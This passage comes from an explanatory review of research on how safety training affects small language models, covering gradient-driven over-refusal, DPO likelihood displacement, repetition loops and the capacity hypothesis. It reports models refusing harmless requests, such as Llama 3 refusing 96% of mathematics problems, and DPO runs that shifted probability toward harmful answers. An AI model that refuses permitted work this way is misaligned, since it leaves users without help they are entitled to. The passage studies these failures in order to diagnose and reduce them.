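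The study's other results suggest a general tendency to refuse. With Alpaca as the benign part of its training data, Llama 3 refused 96% of GSM8K's mathematics problems. With benign prompts built from the triggers instead, it refused 1%, which is a large practical gain. But shared wording can't be the only cause of the refusals, because the mathematics problems share almost no vocabulary with requests for crime.

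The remedy was also incomplete. The paper says it brought refusals below their starting level, but for Llama 3 they were above that level on all five benign test sets. On the harmless half of JailbreakBench, refusals were 10% before training, 96% with Alpaca and 56% with the trigger-based prompts.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain how refusal could spread to harmless prompts even when every training example is labeled correctly. Refusals to different harmful prompts are much alike, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up, while helpful answers and their gradients vary more. They studied chat versions of Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion).

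For a harmless prompt that looks harmful, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a good answer. After one training step on harmful prompts with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\text{change in } m \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}}\big) \cdot g_{\text{harmful}}$$

$g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse or to answer a harmless prompt, and $g_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average gradient from the harmful prompts. If $g_{\text{harmful}}$ is more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{answer}}$, $m$ rises and the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues measured this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

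They then trained on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly benign ones and 100 harmless look-alikes. From each look-alike's gradient they removed the part along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. Compared with ordinary SFT, this projection raised compliance on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 58% to 66% in Gemma, from 66% to 72% in the smaller Llama and from 59% to 70% in the larger one. Adding a loss that separates the internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes raised compliance to between 70% and 77%. The training data included other OR-Bench prompts but none from OKTest, where projection alone helped Gemma by 11 points but the two Llama models by 2 points or less.

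The experiment tests the remedy better than the cause. In the formula, updates from harmful prompts cause the damage, but the method leaves those updates unchanged and alters the ones from look-alike prompts. A direct test would vary how closely the updates from harmful prompts resemble $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and measure whether the rate of refusals on harmless prompts changes as a result.

### When DPO makes both answers less likely

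The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, and the lost probability may go to an answer with the opposite meaning. In this invented example, a model can give one of three one-word answers, and training uses "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one.

| Answer | Probability before | Log-probability before | Probability after | Log-probability after |
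|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | −0.16 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Yes | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.699 | −0.36 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 2.14 to 5.71, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.53, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this "likelihood displacement" and reports it in runs that each used a single prompt and one-token answers. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, while the probability of "Yes" rose. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44. In the 8-billion-parameter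 Llama 3, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never".

The cause is that the preferred and rejected answers are similar. A model scores each token by taking the dot product of its internal state and that token's vector, and DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are $(-3, 1)$ for "No", $(-3, -1)$ for "Never" and $(3, 2)$ for "Yes", where a negative first number represents disagreement and a positive one agreement. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives $(0, 2)$, so the first number, which represents disagreement, cancels out. Moving the state by $(0, 2)$ raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4.

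The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had the chat versions of Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, with refusals preferred. Both models already refused often, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

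These experiments show that DPO can backfire in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and identify the kind of data responsible. They don't explain over-refusal, since the models refused less. Razin and colleagues also didn't check whether answers to ordinary questions got worse. In their safety experiment, the lost probability went to fluent, harmful answers, though in principle it could go to fragments or loops.

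### Why a loop continues

During pretraining, a model learns that text which has repeated a phrase, such as a list or song lyrics, is likely to repeat it again. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Each repetition of a phrase adds another occurrence for these heads to copy from.

A small change at the start can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a model that has written a goodbye repeats it with probability 0.2, then 0.6 after the second copy, 0.9 after the third and 0.99 after every later one. It reaches a fourth copy 11% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9$), and then writes another 99 copies on average. If training raised only the first probability, from 0.2 to 0.4, long loops would become twice as common. If Zhang's emojis played a part, they would have affected this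 first repeat.

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that sustain loops, using four chat models from Google's Gemma 4 family. Two have 26 and 31 billion parameters, and the other two, E2B and E4B, have effective sizes of about 2 and 4 billion. All four sometimes looped when asked for long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, E2B looped in 7 of 8 attempts. In one of these, it listed 47 mostly correct names and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41.

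The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the next repeated token, edited the most promising neurons, and generated full answers again. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed every loop on the prompts used to find it. E4B required edits to three of its 430,080 neurons, and the 31-billion-parameter model required edits to 1,062. In the 26-billion-parameter model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, they switched off three subnetworks.

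On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, with most of the improvement in E4B and the largest model. Editing the chosen neurons worked clearly better than random edits of the same size in E4B, but not in the 26-billion-parameter model, nor in E2B when it reasoned before answering. The ranking of neurons also changed from one looping answer to the next. A few neurons can therefore affect looping, but the experiment didn't find a general mechanism for it. With longer answers, the two larger models sometimes got stuck in a different kind of loop, repeatedly correcting a fact they couldn't recall.

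A repetition penalty, the usual fix for repetitive output, had side effects. At a high setting, E4B wrote "I cannot help with thus" because the penalty had made "that" too unlikely, and 22 of 30 answers to a programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code.

The study better explains how a loop persists than why it starts. It doesn't connect loops to safety training, because Lazaridis and colleagues used finished models and had no versions without safety training to compare. The loops they studied also began on questions near the limits of the model's knowledge, whereas Zhang's began after an ordinary goodbye.

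### Whether small models simply lack capacity

The strict form of the capacity claim is that a small model has no spare parameters for safety behaviour, so it can learn to refuse only by losing something else. If so, among equally safe models of one family, the smallest should lose the most. Better data or gentler training should not remove the loss, because neither adds parameters.

Fu and colleagues' results give the first prediction some support. After ThinkSafe, the loss in reasoning shrank as model size increased in both families, from 7.4 to 3.6 to 0.7 points in Qwen3 and from 3.6 to 1.9 in R1-Distill. The R1-Distill pair is stronger evidence because the larger model lost less even though its harmful answers fell further. Gupta and colleagues' 3- and 8-billion-parameter models also differ in the expected direction on look-alikes.

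The results for the other two methods, SafeChain and OPSA, are less consistent. With both, the larger R1-Distill model lost more than the smaller one. In Qwen3, the smaller models lost 12.7 and 5.1 points with SafeChain, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost none. This pattern looks like an effect of size, but the 8-billion-parameter model may have avoided a loss because the training failed to make it safer, since its average harmful compliance rose from 27% to 34%.

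Sun and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 with the same recipe, so their results are relevant to both predictions. The table shows the models' scores on IFEval. Because IFEval has only about 540 prompts, differences of less than about 5 points could be due to chance.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.6 | 54.7 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 17.2 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
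| SFT with projection | 23.8 | 54.0 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 16.1 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| DPO with projection | 22.4 | 52.9 | 63.4 |

After DPO, the smallest model lost 6.5 points and the largest lost 1.1, which fits the claim that smaller models lose more. But after SFT, the largest model lost the most. DPO also raised the smallest model's StrongReject score by 36 points, about twice the increase in the other two models. Its behaviour had therefore changed more, so the comparison isn't between equally safe models.

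The rows with projection contradict the second prediction. The 0.5-billion-parameter model returned to its starting score on IFEval and kept nearly all its safety gain after SFT, so it evidently had the capacity for both, at least as these two tests measure them. At 0.6 billion parameters, OPSA similarly cut the loss from 12.7 points to 3.7 and made the model safer than SafeChain had.

Similar failures in larger models also weaken the claim that limited capacity causes the loss. Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model lost half its reasoning score after training on 1,000 short refusals, and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma got stuck repeating itself. Earlier researchers had blamed limited capacity for likelihood displacement, but Razin and colleagues produced it by training on a single one-word example, which can't exhaust any language model's capacity. In their safety experiment, the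 refusal rate fell more in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, which is that bad data or too many training steps hurt small models more than large ones. Almost none of the evidence distinguishes this from the possibility that researchers simply trained the small models too hard. Fu and colleagues used the same learning rate and three passes through the data for every model size, and those settings may suit an 8-billion-parameter model better than a 0.6-billion one. Lin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model first gained and then lost commonsense ability during training, so the same run could show a gain or a loss depending on when it stopped.

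To separate these causes, researchers would have to tune the learning rate and training length for each model size, repeat the runs with good and poor data, and compare models that had become equally safe. If the smallest model still lost the most under its own best settings, its limited capacity would be the most likely reason. None of these studies took all three steps.

An easier check is to train a small model on safety and general examples together to see whether it can fit both. Sun and colleagues tried this with their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. SFT on the mixture improved safety much less than SFT on safety data alone, and IFEval scores still fell. Projection did better on both measures in the same models, so a poor result from mixing doesn't prove that a model lacks capacity.
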